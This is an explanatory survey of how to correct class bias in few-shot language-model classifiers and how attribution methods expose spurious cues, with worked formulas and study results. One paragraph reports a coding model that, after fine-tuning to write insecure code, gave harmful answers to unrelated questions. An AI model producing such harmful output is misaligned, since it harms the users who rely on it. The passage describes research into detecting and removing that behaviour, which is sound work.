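A class weight scales every probability for a class by the same factor, but a model may underrate a class only in borderline cases. Lin and You (2024), in *Let the Fuzzy Rule Speak*, therefore developed a method that can treat low, medium and high probabilities differently. It works as follows:

1. The developer prompts the model with labelled examples and records the probability it gives each class.
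2. A search program assigns each class one of 19 functions. One of them, "Don't Change", leaves the probability as it is. Each of the others gives its highest value, 1, at a particular probability and falls in a straight line to zero on either side.
3. The program looks for the combination that best balances overall accuracy and COBias, with a penalty for any class whose accuracy is below 50 percent.
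4. For a new input, the functions transform the probabilities, and the class with the highest result wins. If every result is zero, the original probabilities stand.

For an input p, a triangular function with its peak at b and its ends at a and c equals (p − a) ÷ (b − a) between a and b, (c − p) ÷ (c − b) between b and c, and zero elsewhere. Fuzzy logic uses such functions to express how far a value counts as "low" or "medium", which gives the method its name.

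In one example, Llama-2-13B gave a news article about unemployment claims a probability of 0.42 for World, 0.32 for Business (the correct class), 0.25 for Technology and 0.01 for Sports. The program had given Business a function with a = 0.125, b = 0.25 and c = 0.375, which turns 0.32 into a little under 0.5. The functions for the other classes turned their probabilities into zero, so the corrected prediction was Business.

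The chosen functions show which classes need correction. In three runs on the news dataset, the program did not choose "Don't Change" for any class. On DBpedia, it chose "Don't Change" for at most 4 of the 14 classes. To see which probability ranges benefited, Lin and You sorted the Business articles by their original Business probability. For the 108 articles with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, correction raised the model's accuracy from 9 to 66 percent.

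The function for Business also turns a probability of 0.9 into zero, but a clear Business article still gets the right label if the other classes' results are zero too, because the original probabilities are then used. A developer therefore can't judge the effect of one class's function without considering the others. The functions don't explain why the model gave the unemployment article a probability of only 0.32 for Business. The cause could be a general preference for World or a particular word in the article.

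Lin, Wang and You's 2025 method combines both types of correction. The program assigns each class either one of 30 weights or one of the 19 functions. In tests with one example of each class in the prompt, most classes received a weight, but on six of the seven datasets the weakest class received a function in at least one of three runs.

The following results are averages over the seven datasets for Llama-2-13B with one example in the prompt. The third column leaves out DDI, a dataset about interactions between drugs, because it strongly affects the averages:

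| Correction | Accuracy | Accuracy without DDI | COBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 68.1% | 40.5 |
| Batch calibration | 62.6% | 70.6% | 27.9 |
| Class weights | 69.2% | 74.0% | 14.3 |
| Fuzzy rules, original test | 72.0% | 72.4% | 17.8 |
| Fuzzy rules, 2025 rerun | 67.2% | 73.5% | 15.1 |
| Weights and fuzzy rules combined | 72.2% | 75.4% | 15.0 |

All of the corrections helped, but the combined method's advantage over plain class weights is only 1.4 points without the DDI dataset, and its COBias is slightly higher. DDI also accounts for the whole difference in accuracy between the two tests of the fuzzy rules, which were 69.3 percent accurate on it in the original test and 29.4 percent in the rerun.

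The results on DDI also show that a model can have higher accuracy and still be worse. Most of the drug pairs don't interact, and without correction Llama-2-13B almost never labelled these pairs correctly. With one of the three prompts, the combined method raised accuracy on them from 0 to 80.7 percent. But accuracy on three types of interaction fell from 84.1 to 8.6 percent, from 54.8 to 6.3 percent, and from 88.5 to 11.5 percent. A doctor who wanted warnings about dangerous combinations would probably prefer the uncorrected model, despite its many false alarms.

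The larger Llama-2-70B had the same problem, with a COBias of 31.8. The combined method reduced this to 20.7 and raised accuracy from 66.4 to 76.8 percent. The Llama-2 models date from 2023, so these figures don't show how much the best current models would gain. All the methods also need the model's probability for every class, which some commercial services don't provide.

### How many labelled examples the corrections need

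Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples beyond those in the prompt. Batch calibration needs a batch of test inputs but no labels for them. Class weights, fuzzy rules and the combined method all need additional labelled examples, between 1,000 and 10,000 per dataset for the results in the table. A developer with that many examples is no longer limited to few-shot learning and could fine-tune the model instead.

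Smaller sets also help, but less. With 10 labelled examples, class weights reduced COBias by 9 to 72 percent of its starting value, depending on the dataset. With 100, the reduction was about 57 percent. Accuracy continued to improve up to about 500 examples. Lin and You also tried the fuzzy rules with 10 examples. Relative to their starting values, accuracy rose by 11 percent and COBias fell by 20 percent on a dataset of question types, while accuracy rose by 6 percent and COBias fell by 16 percent on film reviews in five classes.

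Ten examples can't cover all 14 DBpedia classes, so the program would have to choose corrections for at least four classes without seeing any examples of them. Even 100 examples would provide only about seven per class, and one error would change a class's measured accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Contextual calibration is therefore a sensible first step when the support set is of typical few-shot size, and a developer should test the more elaborate corrections on new examples before relying on them.

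### Why a balanced model can still rely on a cue

Correcting the output can make a model's predictions look balanced while leaving a cue's influence intact. Suppose a film title multiplies the odds of "positive" by 9, half of the reviews mention it, and the model has no general preference. If the rest of the evidence averages out, batch calibration divides all the odds by 3. The odds of "positive" are then 3 times too high for reviews that mention the title and 3 times too low for the others. The model may predict both labels equally often, but adding the title to a review still multiplies the odds by 9. Contextual calibration wouldn't detect the problem, because "N/A" doesn't contain the title.

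Fuzzy rules can distinguish between reviews only by their probabilities. If one review gets 70 percent because of its title and another gets 70 percent because the reviewer enjoyed the film, every function gives both the same corrected value.

The classifier from the first section, which labels birds by their background, is an extreme case. It is equally accurate on both classes, so its COBias is zero and there is no imbalance to correct. Because it ignores the bird, it gives a waterbird on land the same probabilities as a landbird on land, and no adjustment of those probabilities can separate them. Training on equal numbers of each class wouldn't help either, since the numbers were already equal. It would take something like retraining on balanced groups to push the classifier towards using the bird.

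Balancing classes of different sizes during training can affect how much a model relies on a cue, but the effect depends on the balancing method. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that the performance of fine-tuned models on their worst group differed markedly between class-balancing methods.

There is also evidence that the cue affects the network before the output. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) examined the hidden layers of networks trained on data with spurious correlations. Networks whose representations there depended more on the cue and less on the class tended to have lower worst-group accuracy. Calibration, class weights and fuzzy rules all act after those layers, so they leave the representations unchanged.

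## How do explanations expose a spurious cue?

An explanation exposes a spurious cue by showing that a prediction depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as a film title, a watermark or one unusual support example. Some methods search the input for the cause, while others search the network's internals, the support set or the weights that training changed.

### Contribution and deletion in a linear classifier

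Take a classifier that gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. The sum s is the log-odds of praise, so the probability of praise is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose the classifier has learned a weight of 1.4 for "Soylent", −0.9 for "dull" and 0.1 for "plot", and zero for the other words in the review "*Soylent Green* has a dull plot". The weights sum to 0.6, so the classifier gives this negative review a 65 percent probability of being positive.

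There are two simple ways to compute an attribution here. A developer can read off what each word contributes to the sum, or delete each word in turn and see how the probability changes:

| Word | Contribution to the score | Probability of praise without the word |
|---|---|---|
| Soylent | +1.4 | 31% |
| dull | −0.9 | 82% |
| plot | +0.1 | 62% |

Both put "Soylent" first. In a linear classifier they always agree, because deleting a word changes the score by exactly that word's contribution. In a neural network they can disagree, because the effect of one word depends on the others. If a network recognizes the film from either "Soylent" or "Green", deleting only one changes nothing, so the developer has to delete the whole title to see its effect.

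The size of a word's contribution doesn't show whether the word is spurious or relevant. "Dull" also has a large contribution, and only someone who knows that "Soylent" is part of a title can tell the difference. Real classifiers have the same problem. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) gives the weights of a classifier trained on film reviews, in which "spielberg" and "animated" counted as praise alongside "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The name of a martial-arts film actor, "seagal", counted more heavily against a film than "failure".

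### Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation

A neural network has no single weight for each word or pixel. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change in response to a very small change in each input number. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for all the inputs.

In the linear classifier, the gradient for a word is its weight, whether or not the review contains the word. Multiplying the gradient by the input (1 if the word is present, 0 if it isn't) gives the word's contribution to the prediction. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) stress that a gradient describes how the prediction would respond to small changes in the input, not what produced it.

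They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides up the score itself. It starts with the class score at the output and passes it back layer by layer. Each neuron hands its share, called relevance, to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij ÷ Σ_i′ z_i′j) × R_j,

where z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. Suppose the score for "horse" is 2, of which neuron A contributed 1.5 and neuron B 0.5. They receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. If two thirds of A's input came from a text tag in the corner of the photograph and one third from the horse, the tag receives 1.0 from A and the horse 0.5. The relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score. Applied to the linear classifier, the rule returns the contributions in the table above.

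The developer sees the explanation as a heatmap over the image. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to recognize smiles in portraits whose watermark was usually bolder when the person smiled. In the heatmap for one unsmiling face, the mouth correctly counted towards "not smiling", but the bold watermark counted against that label. In some of the smiling portraits, the classifier appeared not to use the mouth at all.

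Heatmaps work best for cues that occupy their own part of the input, such as a tag, a watermark or a word. They are less useful when the cue and the object overlap. If every vase in a support set is blue, a heatmap will highlight the vase whether the classifier relies on its color or its shape.

### Concept directions

A concept direction can separate color from shape, because it describes the network's activations (the numbers a hidden layer computes) and not the pixels. The developer collects some examples with the feature and some without it, then finds the direction in which their activations differ. One way is to train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the direction. Pahde and colleagues found that another formula copes better with noise:

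v = cov(a, q) ÷ var(q),

where a stands for the activations and q is 1 for examples with the feature and 0 for the rest. Since q has only two values, v is simply the average activation with the feature minus the average without it.

The developer then calculates how steeply the class score rises along v by taking the dot product of the score's gradient and v. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose average activations are (4, 1) for blue vases and (1, 1) for green vases. The direction v for "blue" is the difference, (3, 0). If the gradient of the "vase" score is (0.5, 2), the sensitivity is 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 1.5, so more blue means a higher "vase" score.

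Both sets of examples should come from the same class, because comparing blue vases with green bowls would give a direction that mixes color with shape. This is awkward in few-shot learning, where all the vases in the support set may be blue. The developer then has to find pictures of vases in other colors or make them by editing.

The developer must also suspect a feature before testing it. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) reduces this problem by generating candidates automatically. For each prediction, its method, FaithTrace, takes 130 short descriptions written by two language models, one of which also receives the image. It uses CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space, to convert each description into a direction in the classifier's activations. It then ranks the descriptions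 by how steeply the class score rises along their directions.

In one test, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. FaithTrace's top description was "wetland habitat", and most of the training images of little blue herons show wetlands. Two earlier methods, which select descriptions by their similarity to an image, produced "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which would fit many bird pictures. For a correctly classified goldfish, FaithTrace's top description was "glass aquarium". FaithTrace ranks only the 130 descriptions it is given, so it can't identify a cue that is missing from them.

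Another approach is to train a second network to find the concepts. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained one that represents each image with a small number of active features, which a person can interpret by looking at the images that activate them most. The second network's weights show which features feed into which others in later layers. To check that these links matter, they replaced the ten most important features for each of 50 classes with their average values. The accuracy of a CLIP classifier fell from 60 to 22 percent, while replacing random features didn't lower it. They search the links for spurious cues without needing a list of suspected cues. Related methods have a mixed record, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that they often find nothing on data unlike the training data.

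### Counterfactual explanations

Removing the title from the review of *Soylent Green* is enough to flip the prediction, so the edited review is a counterfactual explanation. The developer compares the two versions and judges whether the title should have affected the prediction. Counterfactuals suit cues that a heatmap can't isolate, such as color, because a generative model can change a vase from blue to green without changing its shape.

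Developers can also make such edits by hand to test a suspected cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier whose heatmaps for "horse" centered on a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset had this kind of tag. Removing the tag made the classifier much less confident, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

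Replacing a cue can reveal more about a model's reliance on it than deleting it. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, trained the language model BERT on film reviews, some of which included a rating such as "8/10". They edited 100 test reviews that contained ratings. Deleting the rating changed 9 percent of the predictions, while reversing it, for instance from 1 to 9, changed 34 percent. This is probably because the rest of a review usually supports the same label as its rating, so the model can often make the same prediction without the rating, but a misleading rating can still change it.

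The edit must not change the correct label, or the test proves nothing. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this check for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of the word "never". It writes each pattern as a line of code that can test any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a label in two separate parts of the training data.
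3. The program checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often for texts that contain the pattern but belong to another class.
4. A language model removes the pattern from some texts with as few changes as possible. The line of code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model confirms that the text still has the same relevant meaning.
5. The program measures how far the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the suspected label.

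In the task of deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the odds of "contradiction" were 2.86 times as high for pairs containing "never". This correlation alone doesn't show that a classifier uses the word. Of ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava examined, the edits confirmed nine for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, although both had learned from the same data. On film reviews, the edits confirmed none. A correlation in the training data therefore suggests which cues a model might use, but the developer has to test each model separately.

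The second step isn't feasible with a typical support set, since Ravuru and Srivastava used 5,000 examples to find the patterns. But a developer with 50 reviews can read them, list suspicious words, and go straight to the edits.

### Support examples ranked by influence

Another way to explain a prediction is to identify the training examples that most affected it. *CUPID* (2025) defines the influence of an example as the change that would result from leaving it out of training. With a large dataset, it would take too long to retrain the model once for every example. An influence function estimates the effect instead. *Synthesize, Partition, then Adapt* (2024) gives the usual formula:

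I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here L is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights. H contains the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the gradient changes as the weights change. Reading from the right, the formula starts with the gradient for training example z, uses H to convert it into the change in the weights that would result if z counted more in training, and calculates how that change would affect the loss on the test example. A negative value means that making z count more would reduce that loss.

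For large language models, H is too big to compute exactly, and *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that comparing the models' internal representations of examples identified relevant training data more reliably than influence functions did. Few-shot developers can often avoid the approximation by refitting the model without each example in turn. Qu's small classifiers took well under a tenth of a second to fit, so doing this for 50 examples would take less than five seconds. If the support set is in a prompt, the developer only has to delete one example at a time and run the query again.

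Suppose that only one review in the support set mentions *Soylent Green*. A linear classifier trained without that review gives the title no weight. If the other weights stay about the same, the probability of praise for the dull-plot review falls from 65 to about 31 percent. The developer can then read the omitted review and see that it shares only the title with the dull-plot review.

Influence is also useful when the cue isn't a single word. If a model relies on the overlap between two sentences, an attribution may highlight almost all their words without showing the pattern. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reports that for test pairs with high overlap, the most influential training pairs also had high overlap. A person still has to notice what the influential examples have in common, which is hard with thousands of long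 texts but much easier when they can read the whole support set.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues made spurious cues easier to spot by highlighting the words that made a training example influential. Suppose a model has labelled the harmless message "yo! that's sick" toxic, and an influential training example is "shut up!". Highlighting the exclamation mark in the training example suggests that the model may be treating it as a sign of toxicity, which the message alone might not reveal. When the researchers pooled the highlighted words for each film review that contained a rating, the best version of the method almost always placed a rating among the top five words.

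*Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (De Marinis, Kaymak and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for models that outline an object in a new photograph after seeing a few outlined examples, called support images. Many of these models compare each part of the new photograph with each part of the support images. The method converts the similarity scores into shares and averages them over the outlined region to produce heatmaps on the support images. If the model has marked the grass around a dog, for example, the developer can see which parts of the support images led it to do so.

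### Spectral Relevance Analysis

A developer who looks at a few heatmaps can easily miss a cue that occurs in only some of the images. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort large numbers of heatmaps into groups, so that a person can examine the groups. It works as follows:

1. The developer computes an attribution map, usually with LRP, for every available image of a class.
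2. A program shrinks the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison and makes it less sensitive to detail.
3. It measures the similarity of each pair of maps and links each map to its nearest neighbors. A common measure is s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² ÷ 2σ²), which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones.
4. It embeds the maps, giving each one a short list of coordinates. For this it forms the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S, where S contains the similarities and D the total similarity of each map to the others. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues supply the coordinates, and closely linked maps receive similar ones.
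5. A standard clustering method groups the maps by their coordinates. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests how many clusters to look for. If the maps fell into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero.
6. A person looks at the maps and images in each cluster and labels the strategy that they have in common.

SpRAy found four clusters for the horse classifier. The maps highlighted the horse and rider in one cluster, and highlighted hurdles and other equestrian surroundings in another. The maps in the remaining two highlighted the source tag, in upright photographs for one cluster and wide photographs for the other.

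SpRAy also found a cue that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. A second classifier partly recognized airplanes by the padding added to make the photographs square, which was mostly plain blue for airplanes. When the researchers changed the padding, the classifier's output changed considerably.

The sixth step saves labor because the person labels whole clusters, and each image takes the label of its cluster. Many correction methods need such labels to know which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender obtained them this way, although SpRAy had trouble when very few images lacked the usual cue. They also point out that the maps can show attribution to the neurons of a deeper layer instead of to pixels, which can separate cues that overlap in the image, such as a background texture and a color cast. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut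 learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) presented each cluster by averaging its heatmaps, which works well for brain scans because the same structures appear in the same places.

Five support images per class are too few to cluster. But LRP can explain a prediction without the correct label, so the developer of a few-shot model can run SpRAy on unlabelled images that the model assigns to a class.

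### How BEE reads cues from a classifier's weights

The methods above explain predictions for particular inputs, and many others look for cues in a model's mistakes. Mistakes are informative only if the test data contain counterexamples, such as firefighters without a fire truck. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, avoid this requirement with a method called BEE, which examines how training has changed the classifier's weights:

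1. The developer puts a linear classifier on top of a pretrained model that embeds inputs and text in the same space, such as CLIP. The weights for each class start as the embedding of its name, for instance "fire truck".
2. The developer trains the classifier on the labelled examples, leaving the pretrained model unchanged.
3. A captioning model describes the training images, and a program extracts phrases from the captions. A language model and a dictionary of word relationships remove every phrase related to one of the classes.
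4. The program scores each remaining concept c for each class k by comparing its embedding e_c with the trained weights: score = w_k · e_c − min over all classes k′ of (w_k′ · e_c).
5. It sorts the concepts by score and keeps those above the point where the curve bends most sharply.

The second step moves the weights towards a spurious cue because each update in ordinary gradient descent adds embeddings of the class's own examples to its weights and subtracts embeddings of other examples. If many photographs of fire trucks include firefighters, the weights for "fire truck" also move towards "firefighter". The subtraction in the fourth step removes concepts that are similar to every class. A concept can still score highly for several classes, because the program subtracts only the lowest similarity.

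On the waterbird task, BEE listed "forest", "bamboo" and "grass" for landbirds and "lake", "boat" and "lifeguard" for waterbirds. Păduraru and colleagues then applied it to CLIP trained on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, and tested three of the suspected cues. For each one, they generated 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 of the animal with the cue, and checked them by hand:

| Animal | Added cue | Correct without cue | Correct with cue | Assigned to the class BEE linked to the cue |
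|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |

The peafowl result is the most convincing, because nearly all the misclassified pictures were assigned to the class BEE had predicted. In the other two tests, more than half of the pictures with the cue were classified as neither the correct class nor the one BEE had predicted. Accuracy may have fallen there partly because the scene was busier and the dog less prominent.

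Ten other networks trained on ImageNet correctly classified every picture of a peafowl alone, but only 4.6 to 81.5 percent of those with firemen. This suggests that the cue comes largely from ImageNet rather than CLIP's pretraining. On notes from chest examinations, BEE identified "chest examination" as a cue for "no finding". When the researchers added the phrase to every note, the classifier's accuracy on notes that reported a finding fell by 2.2 percentage points. The effect is small, but such errors could lead to missed diagnoses.

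Păduraru and colleagues also tested whether the concepts were useful. They added them to the text prompts that CLIP uses to classify images without further training, for example by naming a background as well as a bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 35.2 to 50.3 percent on the waterbird task but hardly changed on a hair-color task. In another test, they trained classifiers on bird pictures without any minority-group examples and penalized weights that were closer to a BEE concept for one class than for the other. Worst-group accuracy was 57.9 percent with this penalty, 46.6 percent when the penalty used random concepts unrelated to the classes, and 43.2 percent with no penalty.

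None of these tests was few-shot. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class. With five images per class, the weights probably also move towards many incidental details in those images, so BEE's list may contain more false positives. Training the linear classifier took about two minutes even on ImageNet, so a developer could repeat the analysis with different support sets and see which concepts keep appearing.

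A related method works on the weights of language models. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model with LoRA and find the strongest direction in the resulting change to each weight matrix. They prove that this direction approximates an unintended feature if the feature is consistent across the training examples, the task is varied, and the pretrained model would have assigned a low probability to the combination of the two. In one test, a coding model learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Preventing training from changing the weights along the identified directions eliminated the harmful answers, and the model kept 98 percent of its performance on the coding task.

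Unlike BEE, this method doesn't name the feature, so a person has to work out what the direction represents. It is also less reliable with little data, because part of the possible error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. That part is ten times as large with 50 examples as with 5,000.

### Pooling explanations by class

A cue that affects only one class can be easy to miss in a summary of the whole dataset. Suppose a model has 20 classes with 50 test images each, and a source tag drives the predictions for a fifth of the horse images. The tag then dominates 10 of the 1,000 heatmaps, which is 1 percent of the total but 20 percent of those for horses.

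For text, a developer can record the five words that contribute most to each prediction, group the predictions by class, and count how often each word appears. The counts for 100 reviews predicted positive and 100 predicted negative might look like this:

| Word | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|
| enjoyed | 30 | 2 |
| Soylent | 12 | 0 |
| plot | 9 | 11 |
| dull | 1 | 25 |

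"Plot" appears about equally often in both classes, so it is unlikely to explain a difference between them. The other three words each favor one class, and a person can see that "Soylent" is the only one that shouldn't. If 5 of those 12 reviews are labeled negative, the cue is probably also causing errors.

Grouping inputs by predicted class is better than grouping them by correct class, because it counts the inputs that the cue wrongly moved into a class together with the inputs it affects that belong there. Counting top-ranked words, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues do, avoids choosing a minimum attribution score, which might suit long reviews but not short ones.

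Images need more preparation because the same pixel can show different things in different photographs. An average heatmap for the horse class would blur the tag if its position varied, so named concepts or SpRAy's clusters are better units to count.

With hundreds of classes, a person can't examine every cluster. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, ran SpRAy on each class separately and ranked the classes by how clearly their heatmaps separated into clusters. Their score compares the distance between clusters with the spread within them, averaged over several clusterings of the same heatmaps. A person should look first at the classes with the highest scores.

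A high score can occur without a spurious cue, since front and side views of horses might also form separate clusters. The score can also be low when there is a spurious cue. If every vase is blue and the classifier always relies on the color, all the heatmaps may look alike and form a single cluster. The developer can find such a cue only by comparing classes or editing inputs, for example by coloring bowls blue and checking whether the model classifies them as vases.

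Pooling explanations can also help distinguish the two causes of a biased class. If the model predicts "positive" too often and the same title keeps appearing in the explanations, the title is a likely cause. If the excess predictions share no feature, a general bias toward the label is more likely.

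## How often do explanations miss a cue or blame the wrong one?

Explanations usually reveal a cue that is easy to see and that someone already suspects. They often miss subtle or unsuspected cues, and sometimes they highlight a cue that the model doesn't use. Error rates vary with the cue, the explanation method and what the person judging the explanation already knows.

### Models trained to rely on a planted cue

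To count such errors, researchers need models whose cues they know in advance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in three image tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognizing ten breeds of dog. The cues were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared in only one class of images. For example, the tag appeared on the X-rays of children just before puberty.

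To confirm that a model relied on its cue, they added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many moved to the cue's class:

spurious score = P(prediction with cue = cue's class, given that prediction without cue ≠ cue's class).

Models with a score above 0.85 counted as cue-reliant. Models that scored below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as clean. The researchers then compared the explanations of the two kinds of model, using these measures:

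- The Known Spurious Signal Detection Measure (K-SSD) takes an image with the cue and compares the cue-reliant model's explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the cue. A high value means that the method finds a known cue.
- The Cause-for-Concern Measure (CCM) compares the two models' explanations of images without the cue. A high value means that a developer who has only such images gets no warning.
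- The False Alarm Measure (FAM) compares the two models' explanations of images with the cue. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the clean model's explanation with the ideal one. High values mean that the method would incriminate a clean model.

For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Heatmaps computed from plain gradients gave these results:

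| Task | Tag, cue-reliant model (K-SSD) | Tag, clean model (FAM-GT) | Blur, cue-reliant model (K-SSD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |

The heatmaps found the tag moderately well but largely missed the blur, even though the researchers knew where to look. The three other attribution methods they tried did little better on the blur, scoring at most 0.35.

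The false alarms are at least as troubling. On dog pictures, the gradient heatmap suggested slightly more reliance on the tag for the clean model than for the cue-reliant one. With the other three methods, the cue-reliant model scored higher, but by no more than 0.07. A developer who sees a tag highlighted in a heatmap therefore has reason to test the tag, for example by removing it, but not yet to retrain the model.

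Concept directions produced fewer false alarms. They revealed the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for those concepts. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results didn't differ significantly between clean and cue-reliant models. The researchers also tried a program that generates concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and treating each segment as a possible concept. It isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

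Rankings of influential training examples had a similar limitation. If the test image contained the cue, the top-ranked training images tended to contain it too, but the developer had to know to choose a test image with the cue. A developer who looks through a small support set would probably notice a tag or stripes, but a slight blur is easy to overlook.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

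Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants knew that the model might rely on spurious cues and others didn't. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Clean model, not warned | Clean model, warned | Cue-reliant model, not warned | Cue-reliant model, warned |
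|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores rejected the cue-reliant model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for someone who doesn't know the cue. This conclusion is slightly too harsh on heatmaps and concept scores, since unwarned participants who saw them rated the cue-reliant model a point lower than the clean one. But they still gave it a 3, the middle of the scale, and a developer with a deadline could easily release a model with that rating. Influential examples didn't help people distinguish the two models.

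### Why a second study disagreed

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more favorable conclusion by replacing the human judge with a trained detector. For each planted cue, they trained 100 cue-reliant and 100 clean image classifiers. They then trained a second network, the detector, on explanations from 70 classifiers of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. The score is the detector's accuracy, so 50 percent is chance.

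The idea comes from information theory. If the two kinds of explanation are equally common, the lowest average loss that any detector can reach, in bits, is

minimum loss = 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if clean and cue-reliant classifiers produce the same range of explanations and 1 if their explanations never coincide. In practice the detectors rarely came close to the minimum, which is why Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

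The classifiers had to name simple shapes in two artificial datasets. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image:

| Dataset | Cue | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites | Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites | Noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
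| 3dshapes | Stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

All of the methods beat chance. On 3dshapes, the cue-reliant classifiers could be identified from their heatmaps at least 98 percent of the time, even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to a different class. But Cardozo and colleagues could find nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person.

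Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Cardozo and colleagues applied the earlier measures to ideal heatmaps and to random noise, and the CCM was 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise. Their own score clearly separated the two, at 82.3 percent for the ideal heatmaps and 51.2 percent for the noise. Adebayo and colleagues had reported similarities near zero for pairs of random images, so the scale probably depends on how researchers prepare the heatmaps. The CCM is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the heatmaps of two clean models differ. For the tag, three of four attribution methods had CCMs of 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity by Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb. The heatmaps of clean and cue-reliant models therefore did differ, but not in a way that pointed to a tag.

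The larger difference is that Cardozo and colleagues tested each detector on the same cue it had been trained on. The detector had learned from thousands of explanations, each labelled as coming from a clean or a cue-reliant classifier. A developer with one suspect model has no such data. The developer could create some, since few-shot classifiers are quick to train, but would first have to guess which cue to plant. Explanations often contain evidence of a cue, but people who haven't seen that cue before usually can't recognize it, so the two studies are compatible.

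### How accurately SpRAy labels a cue

SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can examine whole clusters, should make unfamiliar cues easier to notice. Delzer and Bender checked its labels against the true ones on sets of 1,000 images. In the versions below, each class had 490 images with its usual cue value and 10 without:

| Task | Cue | Images SpRAy placed in the two minority groups | Share placed correctly |
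|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Tumor or healthy tissue | Color cast from the hospital | None usable, and 11 | 73% for the second |
| Blond or not | Gender | None usable | – |

For background brightness, the labels were nearly perfect, with only two minority placements wrong. For the watermark, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling portraits to a group that really had 10 members. It correctly included 6 of the 10 and wrongly included 24 other portraits.

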